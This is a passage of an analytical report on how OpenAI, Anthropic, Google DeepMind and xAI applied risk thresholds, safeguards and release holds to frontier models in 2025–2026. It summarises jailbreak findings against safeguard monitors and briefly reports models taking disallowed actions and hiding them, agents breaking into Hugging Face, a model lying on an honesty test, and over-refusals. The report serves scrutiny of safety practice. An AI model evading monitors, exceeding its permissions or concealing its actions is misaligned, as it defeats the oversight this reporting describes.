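The last row has the clearest gap, but the comparison favours the agent because SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, chose ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depend on searching the literature. A new model with better search tools would probably score higher on such questions. On SecureBio's virology benchmark, the agent did about as well as o3, succeeding and failing on the same questions. It scored below o3 on two other benchmarks, apparently because the product changed during testing and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning.

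OpenAI also reported specialists' assessments of the agent. SecureBio's staff concluded that its ability to find and combine many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Two virologists who questioned it for about ten hours found that it could handle several parts of a project in one exchange, from background reading to practical advice. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skills, and the agent made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

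On cyberattack and AI research, OpenAI found little difference between the agent and its earlier models.

These results make it reasonable to doubt that ChatGPT agent was safely below the threshold, but they don't explain why OpenAI drew the line between it and o3. If o3 was already close to the threshold in April, a rule that required precautions in cases of serious doubt would arguably have covered it too. OpenAI was cautious in how it treated the agent in July, though it may have been late in applying that caution to the model family.

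### The safeguards

Like Anthropic, OpenAI designed its protections mainly around a user who keeps questioning the model for weeks or months. It also planned for the possibility that the model might help experts make or modify known biological agents, a danger outside the definition of High.

The innermost layer was refusal training, in which OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on "dual-use" subjects, which matter for both legitimate research and weapons. On hard prompts written by testers with doctorates in relevant fields, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not treat as High. On hard prompts resembling those of real users, the figures were 96.9% and 90.5%.

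OpenAI put two automated monitors on all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out biology content and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which assesses whether the user may see the response. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology content. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test set that included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. About a third of what it flagged was harmless, which OpenAI accepted in order to catch more dangerous material.

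If the model's training and the reasoning monitor failed independently at these rates, about 2% of the hardest prompts would get past both. The real figure could be much higher, since a good jailbreak may defeat both at once. Even at 2%, someone who made hundreds of attempts could expect several to succeed.

OpenAI therefore also relied on catching people who misused the agent. It scans conversations, has specialists review suspicious accounts, bans offenders and may report extreme cases to the police. To test this system, OpenAI ran two days of its own testers' traffic through it. The system flagged every active tester's account for human review, and the reviewers banned them all. A real attacker could divide the work among several accounts. OpenAI said it had measures against this but did not report how well they worked.

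OpenAI set up a team to fix flaws found after the launch and a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks. It also planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers in fields such as biodefence. This version would answer detailed dual-use questions but still refuse to help with weapons.

### What outside testers found before launch

Sixteen biologists with experience attacking OpenAI's models tried to get dangerous material out of early versions of ChatGPT agent with safeguards in place. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the cause in some of the 16 cases and decided in others that its policy allowed the content. The testers also reported 25 cases in which the model was too cautious about safe requests.

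The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made the most serious findings. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, its staff found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had given them information that ordinary attackers would not have, including the text of its policy and the monitor's reasoning, so outsiders would probably have needed longer. OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published the system card, it was still planning to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own claim that the repairs were sufficient.

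FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let an attacker past some layers of defence but not all. It warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated this monitoring could undo much of the protection. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

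OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices. People without a background in the subject took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous agents, one with ordinary internet resources and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. On one subject the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other it was 36.9% with and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none. With 33 to 48 people in each group, it could easily have missed a smaller one. The results are also evidence about the safeguards, not about whether the model met the threshold, because participants used a model meant to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its uplift trial on Opus 4, so that trial tested the model's own capabilities more directly.

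### Praise and criticism

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, held the launch up as an example to other companies. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its technical consultant Teran praised OpenAI for using the High classification without waiting for proof, publishing so much detail and inviting outsiders to attack the system. She also approved of the focus on long-running misuse, which gives a company time to notice and intervene. But she was judging the design, and wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months. She asked how well they would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could stop a malicious user.

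Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety claims, was less impressed. He agreed that the agent might have dangerous capabilities but thought models OpenAI had already released might too. He pointed out that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why this would not count as meaningful help.

Stein-Perlman also pointed out that, with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's argument for safety depended on its safeguards for the first time. OpenAI could argue that earlier models were safe even if their safeguards failed, because they lacked dangerous abilities. He considered the new safeguards moderately robust. He thought the weakest assumption was that users would be unable to keep jailbreaking the system, and he expected banned users to open new accounts. Because OpenAI had fixed the flaws its testers found,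 outsiders couldn't tell how hard it would be to find more.

Stein-Perlman had more basic doubts about security. High capability calls for stronger protection of a model's weights as well as safeguards against misuse, but OpenAI wrote only one general paragraph about security and did not state clearly that it had met its own High standard. He thought the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim anyway. The system card for a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, supports his complaint. It repeats almost the same paragraph, which still describes protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent".

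Even so, Stein-Perlman rated OpenAI's work on the launch about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, though he thought Anthropic better in other ways, and better than every other AI company's. He and Teran disagree less than their tones suggest. OpenAI made a cautious classification and did substantial work on misuse, but it gave outsiders almost nothing they could check about the security of the weights.

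### The first High designation in cybersecurity

OpenAI kept the biological designation for the models that followed. It treated GPT-5, released in August 2025, and a version specialised for programming as High in biology, according to the *GPT-5-Codex System Card*. Both stayed below High in cybersecurity, but in November OpenAI predicted in its system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that its models would reach that level "in the near future".

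GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on February 5, 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale cyberattacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

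OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a clearer process this time that used three sets of tests, each with its own threshold. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult, such as active defenders. Earlier models had each failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and OpenAI designated it High without waiting for stronger proof.

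Most of the improvement was in simulated attacks on computer networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight. The two models scored almost the same on the other two tests. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI asked to test the model, found that it clearly beat its predecessor in only one of three categories of challenge and solved none of the longer scenarios in a separate benchmark. An outsider could have read these results as a reason to delay the designation, so OpenAI was cautious in making it.

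OpenAI's safeguards followed the pattern of those for ChatGPT agent, with refusal training, two monitors, enforcement against individual accounts and a programme for trusted users. They were looser in one important way, because OpenAI gave logged-in users the advanced abilities by default. It did so because much of what helps an attacker also helps someone defending a network. Only frequent users of risky functions had to prove their identity.

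The company was also more willing to launch with known flaws. In 1,375 hours of attacks on the main monitor, testers found six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. OpenAI judged these "not blocking" and decided to fix them later. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had patched all seven universal attacks the institute found.

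The label "High" meant a less demanding condition for release in February 2026 than in July 2025, although the comparison is imperfect. Some of the 2026 testing used earlier models and targeted one layer of the defences, and OpenAI argued that its other layers would still catch an attacker. A leaked method for making a pathogen could also do more lasting harm than help with a single intrusion would.

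### Did OpenAI apply all the safeguards its framework required?

A High rating in cybersecurity is supposed to trigger safeguards against both malicious users and the model itself, in case it deceives its developers or sabotages their work while they use it on a large scale inside the company. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against the model itself. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the group argued the release also broke SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, which had taken effect in January.

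OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use of every model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, that internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

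Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him, and two independent commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion, as Model Republic reported. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led the world on measures of autonomy. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

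OpenAI's own evidence partly supports the critics. In the same system card, it admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It also credited GPT-5.3-Codex with "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the network simulations, and reported that US government testers had seen the model keep making progress after tens of hours of work. This does not prove that the model had crossed a line that OpenAI had yet to define. But OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to the two risks, adopting safeguards for cyber capability because it could not rule that capability out, while forgoing them for autonomy because it lacked evidence.

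OpenAI had been monitoring models inside the company for five months, and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to act against its instructions. But OpenAI reviewed the models' actions only after they had happened, and acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate as a formal safeguard against the risks of internal use.

No court or regulator has publicly settled the dispute. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The dispute still matters for the practice claim about drift because OpenAI adopted the stricter label but, in the document announcing it, interpreted its requirements more narrowly.

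The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a model capable of this clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI promised a technical report but did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had reached the still higher Critical threshold. The break-in involved later models, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it does show that the risk OpenAI had put off addressing in February was real within six months.

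### What the newest system card shows

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) compares the company's precautions of August 7, when it could not yet rule out that Astra had reached that level, with its preparations for the High threshold in biology a year earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 the company had decided Astra met the Critical threshold, after the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both.

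OpenAI now accepts that its framework requires safeguards for internal use of GPT-6 Astra, given the model's cyber capability and "ability to act autonomously" (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The safeguards include monitors that can alert staff to stop the model's work, encryption of its weights, and alignment tests that a version must pass before employees can use it. These go well beyond what the company had in place for GPT-5.3-Codex.

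In biology, Astra remains "precautionarily" High. OpenAI now publishes an approximate threshold for each of its tests, which it did not do for ChatGPT agent:

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra | Astra with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
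| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

To be cautious in estimating what a model can do, OpenAI counts each refusal as a success in the final column, since the model might know the answer. Without this adjustment, Astra would pass two of the four tests instead of three. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

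More than a year after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI therefore still has not established that its models meet the High threshold in biology, but it has kept the safeguards. That counts in its favour, because a company that had adopted them only for a single product launch could have cited the uncertainty as a reason to drop them. It is less clear how much of a burden the safeguards now are to maintain, since each new model can reuse much of what OpenAI built for the last one.

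OpenAI also tests for the Critical level in biology, at which a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four current tests. In one, it had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals, and its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set that threshold after consulting 14 outside experts and calls it preliminary. It has begun planning safeguards for models that might cross it.

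### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind handles the same kind of doubt differently. Its safety framework defines critical capability levels, which resemble OpenAI's thresholds, and sets an alert threshold below each one. A model that reaches the alert threshold is close enough to the critical level to need more attention, but Google does not treat it as having reached that level.

Two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, August 1, 2025). The Decoder reported that Google's safety review found the model may have reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The related critical level concerns significant help to people with few resources, which is close to what worried Anthropic and OpenAI. Within about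 ten weeks, all three companies had said publicly that they were not comfortable with how much their best models might help with such weapons.

Google continued to say that the danger was near but had not arrived. Almost a year later, Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, said that no model had reached the critical level, citing tests run throughout development. If one did and Google lacked suitable protections, she said, "then we would not be launching", according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

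Google has used the same approach in cybersecurity. When Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, Google did additional testing on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It concluded that the newer model was more capable but still below the critical level, and wrote in the model card, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, that it would "continue to deploy mitigations". Adding protections before a model reaches the critical level is a form of precautionary escalation.

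Google's approach is weaker than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, however. Once those companies treated a model as having crossed their risk thresholds, they had to argue in public that their safeguards were strong enough for a dangerous model. Google still relies partly on the argument that its models are not dangerous enough to need that level of protection. This may well be correct, and an early warning leaves time to prepare. But outsiders cannot easily see how far a model is above the alert threshold or how far it remains below the critical level. As the models improve without reaching that level, Google's argument depends increasingly on its own reading of its tests.

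In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published any, Google replied that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety tests, as Model Republic reported. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that the new Deep Think had been running on that model from the start. If so, the public had used a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluations of an older one. Google may have tested the new model properly in private, but people outside the company could not have known.

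### What xAI did

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also has rules against helping with weapons. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September 2025, it described a policy under which the model refuses requests that show a clear intent to cause severe harm, with particular emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. xAI found that including this policy in the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation greatly reduced harmful answers. This is a useful safeguard, but a refusal policy is not the same as OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent. A company can adopt one without taking any position on whether its model has become dangerous, and without committing itself to stronger protection when it does.

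xAI's handling of a different risk better indicates how it treats doubt. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Model Republic, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for programming. OpenAI did something similar when it narrowed a rule that GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to have triggered. But OpenAI had accepted the High designation and applied most of the safeguards that came with it, whereas xAI exempted its model from the limit altogether.

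## Which models were withheld or delayed, and what ended each hold?

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022, before it had a safety framework. It trained the model that spring, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and decided to use it for safety research instead of selling it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 statement, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and was wary even of demonstrating what its best models could do. It launched Claude commercially the same month, after a closed trial with partners such as Notion and Quora.

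Anthropic said it ended the hold because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It did not argue that Claude had become safer. This is consistent with the reason for the hold, since Anthropic could no longer set off a race that had started without it, but it means that rivals largely determined when the hold ended. The delay was probably expensive, because by March 2023 ChatGPT was already the best-known product of its kind. The episode is mixed evidence about drift. It shows that Anthropic was once willing to give up a commercial lead, but it also sets a high standard for judging the company's later conduct.

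### OpenAI's open-weight model

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed a model because it was going to be open-weight, meaning that anyone could download the weights, run the model on their own computers and retrain it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already postponed the release in June to give the researchers more time for an unexpected result. On July 11, days before the next planned date, he announced a further delay for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The company released two versions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5.

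Most of the safeguards that OpenAI was building for ChatGPT agent that month are useless for a model of this kind. OpenAI cannot monitor conversations on someone else's computer or ban the user, and a skilled user can train the model not to refuse requests. The company therefore had to consider how dangerous the model would be after an attacker had tried to make it as dangerous as possible.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. For biology, they let the model browse the web and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, on tasks related to creating a threat. For cyberattack, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a programming environment. The resulting models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI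 rated below High in both areas. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier.

This is a more demanding test than checking whether a model refuses bad requests, and OpenAI carried it out before an irreversible step. But the conclusion depends on the two comparisons. Stein-Perlman and others doubted that o3 was safely below the High threshold, and if they were right, scoring below o3 is less reassuring. The comparison with other open models could miss a large total increase in danger if each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last.

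The hold lasted about three weeks beyond the planned date. OpenAI gave up little compared with Anthropic in 2022, but it used the time for the work it had announced and published the results.

### The cyber findings behind the Mythos hold

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. It restricted access mainly because the model was skilled at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system.

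Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine that answered ordinary network traffic. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take control of a remote computer and had a complete working exploit the next morning.

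Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The skill came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, and the change from Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, was large:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits from known Firefox flaws | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Full takeovers of up-to-date open-source programs | 0 | 10 |
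| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |

The Firefox result needs some qualification because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the formal test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps an attack from reaching the rest of the computer. Nearly all the successful runs also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the new model still did better than its predecessors. In separate work, it wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws and got through both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

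Outsiders could check only part of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld their details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld findings, which will let readers confirm later that it had them at the time. It also had professional security contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

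Outside testers supported the main claim. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model was a step up from earlier models, which were already improving quickly, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reposted by OODA Loop. Another tester found that it was the first AI model to break into a simulated corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concluded that the model could on its own attack at least small company networks with weak security. That is a serious ability, but it does not show that the model could defeat a well-defended target with staff watching for intruders.

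### A hold that the policy did not require

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model and the automation of research. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk in these areas remained low. The model was too dangerous to sell because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, which were not one of the policy's main categories.

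In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it alarming that the new version of the policy had failed to catch the danger, but he was somewhat reassured that Anthropic had held the model back anyway. He thought everything came down to trust, because a company that would act sensibly doesn't need the rule and any other company will get around it. He also noted that Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it finished rewriting the policy.

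The second half of Mowshowitz's argument goes too far. In Karnofsky's account of the work on ASL-3, a rule made a well-meaning company finish something it would probably have left undone. But Mowshowitz is right that the Mythos Preview episode is better evidence of Anthropic's judgment in April 2026, because the company went beyond what its rules required, whereas it had mostly followed a rule with Claude Opus 4. The episode is weaker evidence about Anthropic's standards, since a company can end a hold that no rule requires whenever it likes and on its own terms.

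Mowshowitz also described Mythos as the first model since GPT-2 (which OpenAI released in stages in 2019) that a developer had at first withheld from the public entirely, but Anthropic had also withheld the first Claude at first.

### Who used Mythos Preview during the hold

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Beyond the credits, participants paid $25 per million input tokens and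 $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments by which companies bill for AI models).

The partners had fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer of a weaker model would have. Anthropic monitored three kinds of activity, ranging from work that is almost always malicious, such as writing a computer worm, to work that is usually innocent, such as looking for flaws. It blocked none of them, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do, and relied on its choice of partners to prevent misuse.

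Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Early signs during training had worried the company, so it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. It had never done such a review before letting employees use a model widely. Anthropic then relied on the model heavily, and technical staff estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

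A model withheld from customers could therefore still be used inside Anthropic, where some of the dangers that concern the company arise. Anthropic reported that its models had on rare occasions taken actions they were clearly not allowed to take, and in even rarer cases had seemed to hide them. It also found oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. The April restriction did nothing about those risks. The 24-hour review was a new precaution that did address them, but a day is a short time to examine a model that the company believed was a large advance on anything it had built.

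### The dispute over the risk discussion

Critics argued that Anthropic was late in publishing the discussion of Mythos that its policy required. Version 3.0 of the policy set two deadlines for discussing how a new model changed the analysis in the last risk report. Anthropic had to publish this discussion when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the report, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It published the Mythos discussion on April 7.

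*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably missed the first deadline. Anthropic wrote in its April announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The post argues that if giving the model to 40 more organisations counted as public deployment, giving it to Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft earlier should have counted too. It reaches no firm conclusion on the second deadline. Internal use had lasted 30 days by March 25, but the 30-day period began only when Anthropic "determined" that the model was in scope, and the policy neither set a date for that decision nor defined "significant".

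A commenter who does not work at Anthropic defended the company, arguing that a public deployment is most naturally read as one that members of the public can use, and that Mythos Preview had never had one. Others replied that Anthropic itself, in the system card, had cited the public deployment clause to explain why it was publishing the discussion. The first commenter thought that someone might have copied that paragraph from an older card or written it before the plan changed. Another commenter complained that Anthropic has a pattern of implying a commitment and then, when people object, falling back on a narrower reading of it.

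The defence is plausible as a reading of two words. But under that reading, the policy doesn't cover releasing a model to a few dozen of the most important technology companies in the world, which is an odd gap in a document about catastrophic risk. Even so, the harm from a delay of a few weeks was probably small, and the post called most of the dispute nitpicking. Its concern was that Anthropic might be unable to follow its own checklist. In the same weeks, Anthropic was more cautious about release than its policy required, but may have disclosed less than the policy required. This fits a company whose caution depends more on judgment than on procedure.

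### Had Anthropic met its condition for wider release?

At the start of the hold, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It hoped to release models of the same class, but said that before doing so it needed to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" (quoted by Willison). It planned to try the new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

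On June 2, 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing's original 50 or so. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. In the launch post, Anthropic described its April condition as safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse", a stricter wording than it had used in April, and said it now had them.

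Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, not with Mythos Preview. On the same day, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade, describing it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

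The public thus received the new model's abilities in most fields but very little of the ability that had led to the hold. Anthropic still restricts the version without cyber safeguards to approved users, so in that sense the hold on the most dangerous capability did not end in June. This makes the nine-week interval between the hold and the public release easier to defend than a headline would suggest.

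The test results were good but not conclusive. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner made single requests for help with attacks, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and Fable 5 complied with none. In Anthropic's own hacking tests, the model made no progress with the classifiers on, but nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, which made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Anthropic launched the model before the institute had finished that work.

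Whether Anthropic met the condition depends on which version one uses. It met the April wording, since it had clearly made progress on blocking the most dangerous outputs. It had also taken the intermediate step, at least in part, since it compared the jailbreak resistance of Fable 5 with that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and noted that only the older Opus 4.6 had no blocking cyber safeguards. In April it had planned to block all prohibited uses and most of the riskier dual-use ones in models for general release, and the Fable 5 classifiers covered more than that.

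The stricter wording is harder to assess because Anthropic never published a number or a test that would show whether it had been met. Anthropic decided what "reliably" meant and judged that it had met that standard. It also did not explain how safeguards that did not exist on June 2 were ready on June 9. There may be an innocent explanation. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, and final test results may have come in that week. The earlier post may also have described the general problem in outdated language. But an outsider who had taken the June 2 statement at face value would have expected a longer wait. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out how quickly the company had gone from treating existing safeguards as insufficient to releasing a public version.

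The hold also gave defenders less time than the number of flaws might seem to require. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing them was now the slow part. Anthropic tied release to the safeguards rather than to the number of flaws fixed. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, because a model that will not write exploits adds little to the danger from an unpatched flaw.

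At launch, Anthropic promised to narrow Fable 5's cautious classifiers. On September 1, it announced changes that would reduce interventions by 85% on medical and biological questions and, for some users, by about 60% on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). These figures measure only how often the safeguards intervene, so they would be the same whether the classifiers had become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones or Anthropic had accepted a thinner margin of safety. Only tests with real attackers could distinguish between the two.

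### The Commerce Department's order

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

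The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the attack code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic concluded that the method had got through the outer margin of the safeguards, which blocks requests that are probably harmless, and had not given access to the abilities that set Mythos apart.

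Anthropic objected to the order while complying with it. It argued that if the government recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

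By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were not the main problem, and the promises may have mattered at least as much as the new classifier.

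Anthropic did not choose the withdrawal and argued against it, so the episode does not show that the company is cautious. The order is still relevant to the June 9 release decision. Skilled outsiders found a bypass within days, as Anthropic had predicted for minor jailbreaks, and Anthropic says nobody had found a universal one by the end of the month. That supports the company's description of its safeguards, though most of the evidence that the bypass could do little comes from Anthropic. The order also shows that Anthropic and the government had never agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn. Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only after the order.

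### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI came under similar but milder pressure over its next model, GPT-5.6. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to give the model only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

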